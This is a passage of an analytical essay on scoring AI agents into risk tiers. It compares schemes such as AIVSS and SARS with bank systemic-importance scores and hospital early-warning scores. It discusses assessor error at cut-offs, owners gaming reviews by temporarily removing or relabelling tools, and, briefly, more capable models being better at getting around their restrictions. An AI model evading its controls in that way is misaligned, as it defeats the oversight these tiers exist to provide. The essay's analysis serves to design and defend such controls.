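How many of all the possible weightings make the controls mandatory? Four weights that can't be negative and add up to 1 correspond to the points of a tetrahedron, with one corner for each factor. The weightings with w above 0.25 fill a smaller tetrahedron of the same shape, at the corner for the factor rated 1. Its edges are 0.75 times as long, so its volume is 0.75³, or about 42% of the whole. The remaining share is

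1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

About 58% of all weightings therefore put the system at or above the cut-off, and the other 42% put it below.

Ruling out extreme weights doesn't change the split. If every factor must have at least 10% of the weight, the permitted weightings form a smaller tetrahedron around the equal weighting, and the cut-off still divides it 58 to 42. The split does depend on how the analyst samples the weights. The handbook describes a test that draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, then divides each number by their sum. With that method, the system reaches the cut-off if the number for the factor rated 1 is no larger than the average of the other three, which happens exactly half the time. Under either method, the choice of weights largely determines whether this system gets a kill switch.

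Aldridge and Krawciw rate a system like this, an agent that approves or declines payments. At the top of their ranges, it gets 3 for autonomy, blast radius and mutability, but 1 for reversibility, because the harm to a customer whose payment it wrongly declines can't be undone. Here a low score means hard to reverse. It would be more natural for a high score to mean that, as it does when they rate a heavily indebted hedge fund, which gets 2 to 3 for reversibility because forced sales made its losses hard to avoid.

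With equal weights, the paper's ratings give the payments agent a score between 2.0 and 2.5, and the controls are mandatory only at 2.5. If a 3 meant "hard to reverse", the agent would score between 2.5 and 3.0, and the controls would be mandatory across the whole range. A bank should decide which end of each scale means higher risk before it works on the weights.

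## What happens at the boundary between two tiers?

Under the finance score, a system that scores 2.49 needs neither a drift monitor nor a kill switch, while one that scores 2.50 needs both. Every tier scheme has jumps like this, so a small scoring error can change which controls an agent needs if its score is near a boundary, but not if its score is well inside a tier.

### The jump

OWASP tells teams to act only on differences in AIVSS scores that cross a band boundary, so they would treat 7.0 and 8.9 the same and 6.9 and 7.0 differently. But if the decimals don't measure real differences in harm, the gap between 6.9 and 7.0 means no more than any other gap of that size. AIVSS also rounds scores to the nearest tenth before assigning a band, so a raw score of 6.95 is High and 6.94 is Medium.

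OWASP gives a score of 7.1 to a long-running assistant whose goals an attacker slowly shifts. It rates the assistant's autonomy "partial", partly because a person has to keep talking to it for the attack to continue. Another assessor might decide that constant human involvement means no autonomy. The sum of the agent's property scores would then fall from 6.5 to 6.0, and its overall score would be 6.7, or Medium.

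Some jumps in controls are unavoidable, since a system either has a kill switch or doesn't. Other controls, such as spending limits and the frequency of monitoring, could rise gradually with the score. A jump does little harm if designers would be almost indifferent between the two sets of controls at the cut-off, because either set would then suit an agent near it about equally well. But the 7.0 cut-off in AIVSS comes from CVSS, so we have no particular reason to expect designers to be indifferent there.

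### How often is the tier wrong?

Suppose an agent's true score, meaning the average it would get from a very large number of careful assessors, is 6.7. The cut-off for High is 7.0, and single assessments vary around the true score with a standard error of 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 standard errors above the true score. If the errors are normally distributed, one assessment has about a 23% chance of putting the agent in High. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth raises the chance to 27%, because the assessment then only has to reach 6.95.

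| True score | Chance of a High rating (no rounding) |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 6.4 | 7% |
| 6.7 | 23% |
| 6.9 | 40% |
| 7.0 | 50% |

A standard error of 0.4 is optimistic for SARS. A change of one level on a factor moves the score by 0.56 or 0.74, so the standard error can be as low as 0.4 only if the assessor is off by a level on each factor no more than about 7% of the time.

The inbox cleaner is a harder case, because lowering any one of its five ratings by a single level makes it Medium. Suppose the ratings Hossain and colleagues give it are correct, and an assessor rates each factor independently, with a 10% chance of going one level too low and a 10% chance of going one level too high, except that the two factors already at 3 can't be rated higher. The assessor then has a 33% chance of placing the inbox cleaner in Medium, despite getting each factor right at least 80% of the time.

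In practice, an organisation sees the assessed score and has to guess the true one. That guess should depend on how common high-risk agents are. Suppose true scores across a company average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is again 0.4. An agent assessed at 7.2 then has an expected true score of

5 + (7.2 − 5) × 1² / (1² + 0.4²) ≈ 6.9

and only a 39% chance of truly being at 7.0 or above. There are many more agents just below the cut-off than just above it, so more of them get there by mistake. This doesn't mean the company should treat the agent as Medium, since a 39% chance of serious danger may be plenty.

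### Would a second assessor agree?

Exam boards have the same problem with pass marks. Decision consistency is the share of candidates who would get the same pass or fail result on two equivalent versions of an exam. Decision accuracy is the share who get the result their true score would earn. A company can measure decision consistency without knowing any agent's true score by having two assessors rate the same agents independently.

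If an agent has a probability p of being rated High or above, two independent assessors put it on the same side of the cut-off with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The figure is 65% for the agent with a true score of 6.7 and 56% for the inbox cleaner, which is only slightly better than chance.

Agreement averaged over all agents looks much better than agreement near a cut-off, because most agents are far from any cut-off. On the SARS leaderboard, 48 of 1,299 evaluations scored High or Critical. Two assessors who each picked 48 evaluations at random would agree on 93% of the 1,299. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two assessors agreed on 95%, kappa would be only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. A scheme should report kappa, or the agreement rate for agents near the cut-off, alongside the overall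 figure.

Hossain and colleagues found that the detection rate for malicious skills ranged from 35% to 95% across four language models acting as evaluators. The choice of rater can therefore matter more than most of the adjustments designers argue about. But detecting a malicious skill is a different task from placing an agent in a tier, so these figures don't measure how often evaluators would assign different tiers. Even one model may not repeat its own ratings, because Hossain and colleagues run their evaluator with a little randomness.

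They suggest combining several evaluators in live use. Averaging four equally good, independent assessments would cut the standard error from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of error from 23% to 7%. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all the evaluators share, and one bad evaluator can distort the mean. For example, adding Mixtral, which scored skills far lower than the other three models, lowers the mean by almost a point but hardly changes the median.

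### How banks stay under the line

The errors described so far were unintentional. The best documented additive tier system in regulation, the Basel Committee's scoring of banks, shows what can happen when those being scored have a reason to stay below a cut-off. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the committee, which sets international banking standards, has scored the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure could do. Banks with high scores must fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses.

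*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) describes the original formula, which has twelve indicators in five equally weighted categories.

| Category | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities issued | 6.67% |
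| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting | 6.67% |

For each indicator, a bank gets its share of the total for all banks in the sample, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Its score is the weighted average of these shares. The current method has fourteen indicators in the same number of categories, according to the ECB (2023).

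A bank joins the list of global systemically important banks when its score reaches 130 basis points, and each bucket above that threshold is 100 points wide. The lowest bucket carries a capital surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The next three carry 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, and the fifth carries 3.5%. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore has to hold €5 billion of extra capital at 130 points and none at 129. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025) reports that, on the 2025 list of 29 banks, Deutsche Bank moved down from the second bucket to the first and two other banks moved up from the second to the third.

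The formula can also miss a bank that dominates the world's payments but does little else. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, explains that the substitutability subscore can't exceed 500 points. That category can therefore add at most 100 to the total, so such a bank could stay below 130, although supervisors can list a bank on their own judgement in exceptional cases.

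Ten of the twelve original indicators, with 87% of the weight, come from the balance sheet on the last day of the bank's financial year. Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* explains that the resulting surcharge lasts at least a year in the United States. A bank could therefore lower its surcharge for a year by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice known as window dressing.

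Garcia and colleagues looked for year-end dips in the scores of 166 EU banks. They used the banks' quarterly reports from late 2014 to early 2020 to estimate each bank's score at other times of year. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 basis points across all the banks, by about 20 for the banks on the list, and by more than 70 for some of those. Without the dip, up to 13 banks would have faced higher capital requirements in at least one year. Three of them would have joined the list and ten would have been in a higher bucket. Six banks dipped into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019. Garcia and colleagues put the total capital relief for the 13 banks at more than €31 billion.

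The count of 13 comes from comparing estimated scores in other quarters with officially reported scores at year-end. When Garcia and colleagues estimated the year-end scores the same way, the count fell to nine. It fell to five when they also assumed that banks outside the EU shrank sharply at year-end, which would raise the EU banks' shares.

Banks can also shrink in December for innocent reasons, such as taxes or customers who want cash. But listed banks with less spare capital shrank more than other listed banks, which is hard to explain by customers' habits. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, similarly found larger reductions at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that the Committee's research attributes about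 half of the year-end contractions to window dressing. Banks therefore seem to shrink deliberately at year-end, though probably by less than the raw falls suggest.

### Removing a tool before the review

An agent's owner is in a similar position if the review checks the agent's tools on one day and the tier lasts for a year. The owner can disconnect the payment tool, get the agent rated, and reconnect it the next morning. This is much easier than shrinking a bank, because it may take only one line in a configuration file. (Splitting the capabilities between two agents is another way to get the same result.)

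Relabelling is easier still. Suppose the inbox cleaner's owner replaces "delete" with "archive", but the archive empties itself every night. An assessor who reads only the description might lower irreversibility from 3 to 1, which would reduce the score from 7.2 to 6.1. If the archive kept everything for a year, the lower rating would be fair, and the scheme would have given the owner a reason to make the agent safer. The reviewer has to find out what the tool does and whether the change will last.

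To counter window dressing by banks, the Committee proposed averaging their indicators over the year. It consulted on month-end, quarter-end and daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a move towards quarterly averages undid much of US banks' window dressing of capital ratios. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, from the trade publication Risk.net, warns that the change could also reduce how much business banks can take on.

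A scheme should score an agent on the most dangerous set of permissions it held at any one time during the period, taken from access logs rather than from the owner's description. Averaging the permissions would understate the risk. An agent that can make payments on one day in thirty has an average payment authority close to zero, but one day may be enough to empty an account. The drawback of using the most dangerous set is that an owner who permanently removes a tool must wait for the old permissions to drop out of the record before the agent's tier can fall.

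### Cut-offs that go out of date

A cut-off can also become wrong even if no agent changes. The BIS fixed the bank thresholds at end-2012 values. In AI, fixed cut-offs can become outdated quickly, including those for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and a common cut-off is 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

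In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concludes that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some very capable ones. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead.

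The statement covers only "most" models, so the very strongest ones may have used more, as one reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the figures, points out. A 10²⁶ rule may still catch the models at the very top, but it can't reliably separate frontier models from the rest.

If developers needed only a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability, lowering the cut-off tenfold would help for about two years. The lower cut-off would also cover older, weaker models that developers trained less efficiently. Compute is an input, so the OECD handbook's warning about confusing inputs with outputs applies here. A compute cut-off works better as a cheap first screen, followed by tests of the model's abilities. McCandlish likewise wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

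Kaplan discusses another single measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories pace their progress with limits based on loss and other measurements. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with equal loss could therefore differ greatly as agents.

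Cut-offs on agent scores can become outdated for the same reason. None of the ten agent properties in AIVSS measures the underlying model's capability, so a company can swap in a much better model without changing any rating, even though the new model might make fewer mistakes or be better at finding ways around its restrictions. Changing the model that does the rating causes a different problem. Hossain and colleagues rerun an evaluation when that model changes, but a harsher one would push skills over the cut-off even if the cut-off stayed the same.

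Exam boards deal with changes in difficulty by repeating some questions from one year to the next. A company could do something similar by keeping a few dozen reference agents, with their permissions and models frozen, and rescoring them whenever it changes the rubric or the rater. If their scores rise by half a point, the company should raise the cut-off by about half a point. The company still needs new tests and incident records to find out whether newer models have made the same permissions more dangerous, because the reference agents' models are frozen.

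### Softening the edge

Designers can reduce the damage from a sharp cut-off by sending borderline agents to a human reviewer. If scores have a standard error of 0.4, reviewing every agent that scores between 6.34 and 7.66 would leave an agent with a true score just below the 7.0 cut-off only a 5% chance of being rated High without review. In the company whose true scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, about 10% of agents would fall inside that band. If the same share of the Defense Department's 103,000 agents needed review, spending an hour on each would take one person more than five working years. The reviewer also has to learn something new about the agent, for instance by testing it, because rereading the same form mostly reproduces the same errors.

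Another remedy is to use different cut-offs for moving up and down. An agent might enter High at 7.0 and leave only when it scores below 6.5. With a single cut-off, an agent whose true score is exactly 7.0 has a 50% chance of dropping to Medium at each new assessment. Lowering the exit to 6.5 reduces that chance to about 11%. The drawback is that two identical agents at 6.7 can be in different tiers because one of them used to score higher.

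Separate cut-offs for entering and leaving a bucket wouldn't have stopped the six banks that shrank temporarily every year. A lower exit cut-off only holds a bank in a bucket it has already entered, and these banks' official scores came from the days when they were small. Separate cut-offs also wouldn't stop an owner who removes a tool before an agent's first review, so the scheme also needs a way to detect changes between reviews.

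OWASP recommends a new assessment at regular intervals, when new kinds of attack appear, and whenever there is a material change to the system, such as a new tool, model or memory store. This would catch the payment tool when it came back, as long as someone other than the owner decides what counts as material. It would be safer for the company's access system to block any new permission until someone has confirmed the tier. Software can redo the sum instantly, but people may have to redo the ratings, and owners of agents that change every week will complain about the delay.

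### Letting the costs of error set the cut-off

None of these remedies shows where the cut-off should be. Decision theory has a simple answer if designers can put a cost on each kind of mistake. Let C_over be the cost of giving an agent stricter controls than it needs, and C_under the expected extra loss from giving it controls that are too weak. If p is the probability that the agent belongs in the higher tier, the expected cost of choosing the lower tier is p × C_under, and the expected cost of choosing the higher tier is (1 − p) × C_over. The higher tier is cheaper when

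p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If unnecessary controls cost €2,000 a year and missing ones cost €38,000, the company should choose the higher tier whenever p, the probability that the agent is truly High, is above 5%. The agent assessed at 7.2 has a 39% chance of truly being High, so the company should place it in the higher tier.

The company can turn this rule into a cut-off on the assessed score. With the same distribution of true scores and a standard error of 0.4, p reaches 5% at an assessed score of about 6.6. If the two mistakes were equally serious, the cut-off would be about 7.3, because so many of the agents assessed just above 7.0 have true scores below it. The best cut-off therefore moves by 0.7 points depending on how serious each mistake is, even though the definition of High stays the same.

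A company that does this has to estimate p, ideally from a record of which agents at each score went on to cause incidents, but new schemes don't have such records yet. The company also has to count reviewers' attention as part of C_over. Otherwise a large C_under pushes most agents into the higher tier, where tired reviewers start approving everything.

A harder problem is that C_under, the loss from placing an agent in too low a tier, can vary widely between agents with similar scores, such as an inbox cleaner on a lawyer's mailbox and one on a shopping account. SARS rates confidential data only one step above internal data, which adds 0.56 to the score, but the possible loss might be a hundred times larger. The lawyer's agent should then move to the higher tier at a much lower probability of danger. A single cut-off for all agents can't allow for this unless the score already reflects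 the loss from each mistake.

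## When does a plain sum sort well?

A plain sum works best when every factor raises risk, the factors tend to rise together, and someone has checked the total against later outcomes. Psychologists have studied such sums since the 1950s, and British hospitals use one to decide how urgently a patient needs a doctor. These sums often work better than the objections to adding suggest.

### Sums against experts

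Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's predictions of an outcome with predictions from weighted sums of the same factors. The weights were either fitted to past cases, all equal, or random. Dawes first put the factors on a common scale and set their signs so that a higher value always pointed to a higher outcome. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

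| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

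Equal weights beat the average human judge in every row. They also beat fitted weights in every row except the psychiatric patients, by far the largest sample. Weights fitted to a small sample pick up chance patterns that don't recur in new cases. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor to do better than equal weights. For the ten agent properties in AIVSS, that would be 150 to 200 cases with known outcomes. Until OWASP has those, equal weights are a sensible default.

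Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors rated biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease on several features and then gave each an overall severity rating. The overall rating didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the feature ratings did.

The ellipses are the most interesting case for agent scores because they show that a plain sum can sort well even when the true value depends entirely on interactions. Each ellipse's value was calculated by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated at 0.97 with that value, because raising any one feature raises the value, whatever the other two are.

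But a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct tiers. An example is the company whose policy rates an agent as high risk if it combines private data with outbound messaging, or untrusted input with payment authority. Across the 16 possible agents, the number of capabilities correlates at 0.76 with the policy's rating, a higher correlation than for any method in the first four rows of the table. Yet a cut-off of three capabilities misses the two agents that have only a dangerous pair, and a cut-off of two wrongly flags four agents.

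Dawes defends judging scores by correlation because most decisions involve picking the best of a set, so only the order matters. That is true of admitting students, but sorting agents into tiers requires placing each agent on the correct side of a fixed cutoff.

### When the weights hardly matter

Suppose one designer scores agents as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, with both factors standardised. If r is the correlation between the factors, the correlation between the two designers' scores is

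(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If the factors are uncorrelated, the scores correlate at 0.80, an example Dawes gives. If the factors correlate at 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.98, so the choice of weights makes little difference. If the factors correlate at −0.8, the scores don't correlate at all, and the ranking depends heavily on the weights chosen.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much less variance a model explains when it uses equal weights instead of the true ones. Take k standardised, uncorrelated factors whose true weights are equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Weighting them all at 0.5 reduces the share of the outcome's variance explained by k/48 on average. (Wainer prints k/96 because the proof omits the density of the uniform distribution, which is 2 on this interval.) With three factors, the true weights would explain about 81%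 of the variance and equal weights about 75%.

Wainer's two conditions for a plain sum are that the factors correlate positively and that each points in a known direction, so designers should drop any factor whose direction they don't know. Watson's value alignment factor, as published, fails the second condition. The model's ability is a harder case because a more able model makes fewer mistakes but may be better at getting around restrictions. A designer who can't tell which effect is larger shouldn't add ability to the score.

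The first condition is also the reason equal weights hardly changed the SARS scores of typical malicious skills.

### Adding up log-odds

A sum can also represent factors that make each other worse, if it adds the right quantity. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). A logistic model adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Raising the score on factor i by one point adds bᵢ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power bᵢ. Effects that add in the log-odds therefore multiply in the odds.

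In *Logistic early warning scores to predict death*, Chiu, Villar and colleagues (2019) fitted a model like this to 13,631 patients recovering from heart surgery. The outcome was death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned return to intensive care within 24 hours. According to the model, an alert patient breathing room air, with 96% oxygen saturation and otherwise median vital signs, has a risk of about 0.17%. Needing a little extra oxygen raises the risk to 0.6%, and confusion alone raises it to 1.1%. A patient with both has a risk of 3.8%, which is an increase of 3.6 percentage points, although the two separate increases add up to only 1.3.

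The criticism that additive scores ignore combinations holds only when designers treat the total as an amount of harm. If they treat it as log-odds and fit it to outcomes, each factor adds more risk to an agent that is already risky.

The four inequalities still apply, because a cut-off on the probability is a cut-off on the sum. The company's policy fails because it covers two different harms, and scoring each harm separately solves this. Suppose leaks and fraudulent payments each start with a probability of 0.01%, and each relevant capability multiplies the odds by 30. An agent with private data and outbound messaging then has an 8.3% chance of a leak. An agent with private data and untrusted input has a 0.3% chance of each harm, or about 0.6% in total. The company can multiply each probability by the loss from that harm and add the results, which puts both dangerous pairs above both safe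 ones if the two harms cause about the same loss.

### Points for vital signs

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is probably the closest medical counterpart to an agent score. A nurse records a patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each sign adds 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and being on extra oxygen adds 2 more, so the total runs from 0 to 20. A patient whose total reaches 5 needs an urgent review by a doctor or equivalent, and one whose total reaches 7 needs an emergency team.

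NEWS also prompts a review when any single sign scores 3, even if all the others are normal. Under the original 2012 rules, a single 3 brought the same response as a total of 5. Researchers can therefore compare how well a rule that lets normal signs compensate for an abnormal one predicts deaths and cardiac arrests against one that doesn't.

In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) recorded whether patients died, had a cardiac arrest or were unexpectedly admitted to intensive care in the 24 hours after each set of measurements, across 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. In the range they studied, totals of 3 to 5, each extra point roughly doubled the risk, so NEWS points there behave much like steps on a logarithmic scale. The odds of one of these outcomes were about a quarter as high for patients whose total of 3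 came from one very abnormal vital sign as for patients with a total of 5.

Adding the single-sign trigger to the cut-off of 5 would have raised calls to doctors from 220 to 307 a day, and bad outcomes caught from 2.99 to 3.08 a day. That is nearly a thousand extra calls for each extra outcome caught, compared with about 74 calls per outcome caught using the total alone.

The same figures also support using the trigger. Adding it to the total cut the share of bad outcomes missed from 6.4% to 3.7%, so it caught about two in five of the cases that the total alone had missed. A thousand extra calls is too many for a hospital ward, but a company might accept a thousand extra reviews to stop one agent that could empty its accounts.

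### More comparisons with the single worst sign

Some hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, call an emergency team whenever any one vital sign passes an extreme value. *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2016) tested 44 sets of such rules against NEWS on 103,998 hospital stays. It measured NEWS by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a set of measurements followed by a bad outcome scores higher than one that wasn't. Random scores would give 0.5. NEWS reached 0.88 for three bad outcomes combined, 0.91 for death alone and 0.78 for cardiac arrest alone.

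A single-sign rule has no cut-off score to vary, so Smith and colleagues compared the share of bad outcomes each set of rules caught with its share of false alarms. All 44 sets did worse than the NEWS curve. Some caught more bad outcomes than a NEWS cut-off of 7, but all of those also produced more false alarms.

Both studies come from the same hospital, and several of their authors had ties to the company whose software recorded the measurements. Staff could also call for help whenever they were worried. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of a respiratory unit, found that one extreme value tended to prompt escalation more than several mild ones did. If the Portsmouth staff did the same, patients with one extreme sign got help sooner, which made the sign look less dangerous in the data than it was.

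A total score doesn't always sort patients better than single measurements do. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,586 emergency patients in Oslo.

| Outcome | AUROC, total above 6 | AUROC, any one extreme sign |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intensive care | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Critical care in the emergency department | 0.68 | 0.69 |

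Only the difference for death was statistically significant, and both methods performed poorly. Oslo's limits are stricter than those that earn 3 points in NEWS. A breathing rate of 25 earns 3 points in NEWS, but it has to exceed 40 to meet Oslo's limit. Jarvis and colleagues suggest similarly extreme limits for single signs, set so that the risk matches that of a total score of 5. However, Oslo had already used its rule to decide which patients got a special team, which may have influenced who received critical care.

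In response to the Portsmouth evidence, the Royal College of Physicians, which publishes NEWS, downgraded the single-sign trigger but kept it. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) still calls for an urgent review of any patient who scores 3 on a single sign, mainly to find the cause. It also lets a worried clinician override the score.

Fitting the weights to outcomes helps a little. In the heart-surgery patients, Chiu and colleagues' logistic score had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for NEWS. They also tried random forests and a small neural network, which can detect interactions that a sum misses, but neither did significantly better than the logistic score. A good sum therefore captured nearly all the predictive information in the current readings of these vital signs.

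These results may not carry over to agent tiers. NEWS is much less accurate in the surgical patients than in Portsmouth's general population, so a score can lose accuracy when people apply it to new cases. NEWS also predicts the near future best. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* reports an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours of an emergency visit, but 0.77 for death at any point in the hospital stay. Nurses recalculate NEWS at least every twelve hours, while an agent's tier may last for months.

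Good prediction doesn't guarantee better care either. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, pooled eleven studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower where staff used NEWS. They rate this evidence as low-certainty because most of the studies only compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score.

### Do an agent's ratings rise together?

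The Royal College of Physicians gives a reason why adding scores for vital signs works for patients. One vital sign is rarely very abnormal on its own. A fever, for example, usually speeds up the pulse or breathing too. The total therefore combines several imperfect measurements of the same illness.

Model abilities behave similarly. Researchers give many models the same tests and calculate how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain.

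- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *One Capability or Many* (2026) puts it at 79%.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks.
- An earlier study of models on a public leaderboard found 66%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

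The methods and benchmarks differ, so the spread between these figures means little.

Models still specialise in ways that a single score doesn't show. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability score predicts most benchmark results well. It also describes a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which it calls "Claudiness". An average of standardised test scores is probably fine as a rough measure of a model's ability, and designers needn't spend long on the weights.

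The same training improves a model's coding and science skills together, but deployers choose each permission separately, such as whether an agent can read mail, keep memory or make payments. Some of these choices may still have the positive correlations that a sum needs, because a company that trusts an agent might give it more tools and less supervision.

Good security practice, however, tends to pair a high rating on one factor with a low rating on another. A careful company requires human approval for an agent that can make payments, and keeps payment tools away from an agent that reads strangers' messages. The weights matter most for uneven profiles like these, which a sum handles worst. Owners can also change a rating to get a lower tier, whereas a patient can't switch off a fever before a nurse's assessment.

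A company can test the condition before it adopts a score by calculating the correlation between every pair of factors in its register of agents. A strong negative correlation is a good reason not to add those two factors. A positive correlation is only partly reassuring, because the agent that breaks the pattern may be the one that matters. For example, if nearly every agent with payment authority needs approval, the rare one that doesn't will hardly affect the correlation.

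### Tiers that follow expected harm

If tiers should reflect risk, no agent should have a higher expected harm than an agent in a higher tier. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers by expected harm. Their memo reports on a meeting the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They wanted developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm where possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and to use written scenarios where the estimates would be too uncertain.

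Two of the memo's recommendations for advanced AI systems also apply to a company's inbox cleaners. The first is that assessors should model the environment a system will operate in as well as its capabilities. The second is that tiers should have safety buffers that grow with measurement error and the severity of the risk, so that a borderline system is placed in the higher tier.

Rating probability and severity in bands, then adding the ratings, can get the order badly wrong. Suppose a scheme gives 1 point for a probability below 10% and 2 points for one from 10% to 50%. It also gives 1 point for a loss below €10,000 and 2 points for one from €10,000 to €1 million.

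| Agent | Probability | Loss | Points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | €900,000 | 1 + 2 = 3 | €81,000 |
| B | 11% | €11,000 | 2 + 2 = 4 | €1,210 |

B gets the higher score, though A's expected loss is 67 times as large. Multiplying the points gives A 2 and B 4, which is also the wrong order. The error is possible only because A's loss is larger and B's is more likely. As before, adding works best when the factors rise together. If more probable harms were always at least as severe, the points could tie two agents but never reverse them.

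Even a careful example of a risk matrix can misrank risks. Caputo and colleagues give one in which an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are unacceptable. These ratings match a ranking by expected harm only if serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as minor harm. If it is a thousand times as bad, the "acceptable" 1% chance of serious harm has over ten times the expected harm of the "unacceptable" 95% chance of minor harm. The memo says that each category should correspond to quantitative measures, and this example is a good reason to insist on that.

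### Detecting malice is not predicting harm

NEWS became accepted because researchers could compare its scores with what happened to patients afterwards. The published tests of SARS and its companion benchmark instead measure whether an evaluator can recognise skills already labelled malicious. A score could do that perfectly and still be of little use for judging the inbox cleaner, which nobody designed to cause harm but which can delete the wrong invoices.

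*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* comes closer to measuring harm, because it runs suspicious skills in a sandbox and records what they do. Confirmed attacks were concentrated in a few powerful tools, such as those that execute commands, write files or install further skills. Almost none involved read-only tools, even though agents used them often. This is evidence that permissions deserve a lot of weight.

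The sandbox experiment can't show whether a low score means low risk. It tested only skills that both the first stage of the benchmark and an independent scanner had flagged, so it has no results for the skills that looked safe, which a low tier would leave almost unsupervised.

A better test would score every agent before deployment, then record incidents and their costs for a year. Supervision would complicate the results, because a dangerous agent under close watch may cause fewer incidents than a moderately risky one that nobody watches. The Portsmouth study partly avoided this problem. At the time, the hospital required staff to respond to a total of 6 or more but not to a single 3, so the records show what usually followed when no rule required action.

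A company could do something similar by calculating a new score for several months while its existing rules still decide the controls. It could then check whether incident costs rise from tier to tier, and whether any expensive incidents came from agents that the new score would have placed in the lowest tier.

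## What do rules that forbid offsetting look like?

The simplest rule that forbids offsetting uses an agent's most dangerous rating and ignores the others. An additive score is the opposite extreme because it lets safer ratings fully offset a dangerous one. Many rules lie between the two, and a single formula covers most of them.

### From the average to the worst rating

The formula is the weighted power mean. If the weights add up to 1, it is

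M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. M is close to the lowest rating when p is very negative and close to the highest when p is very large.

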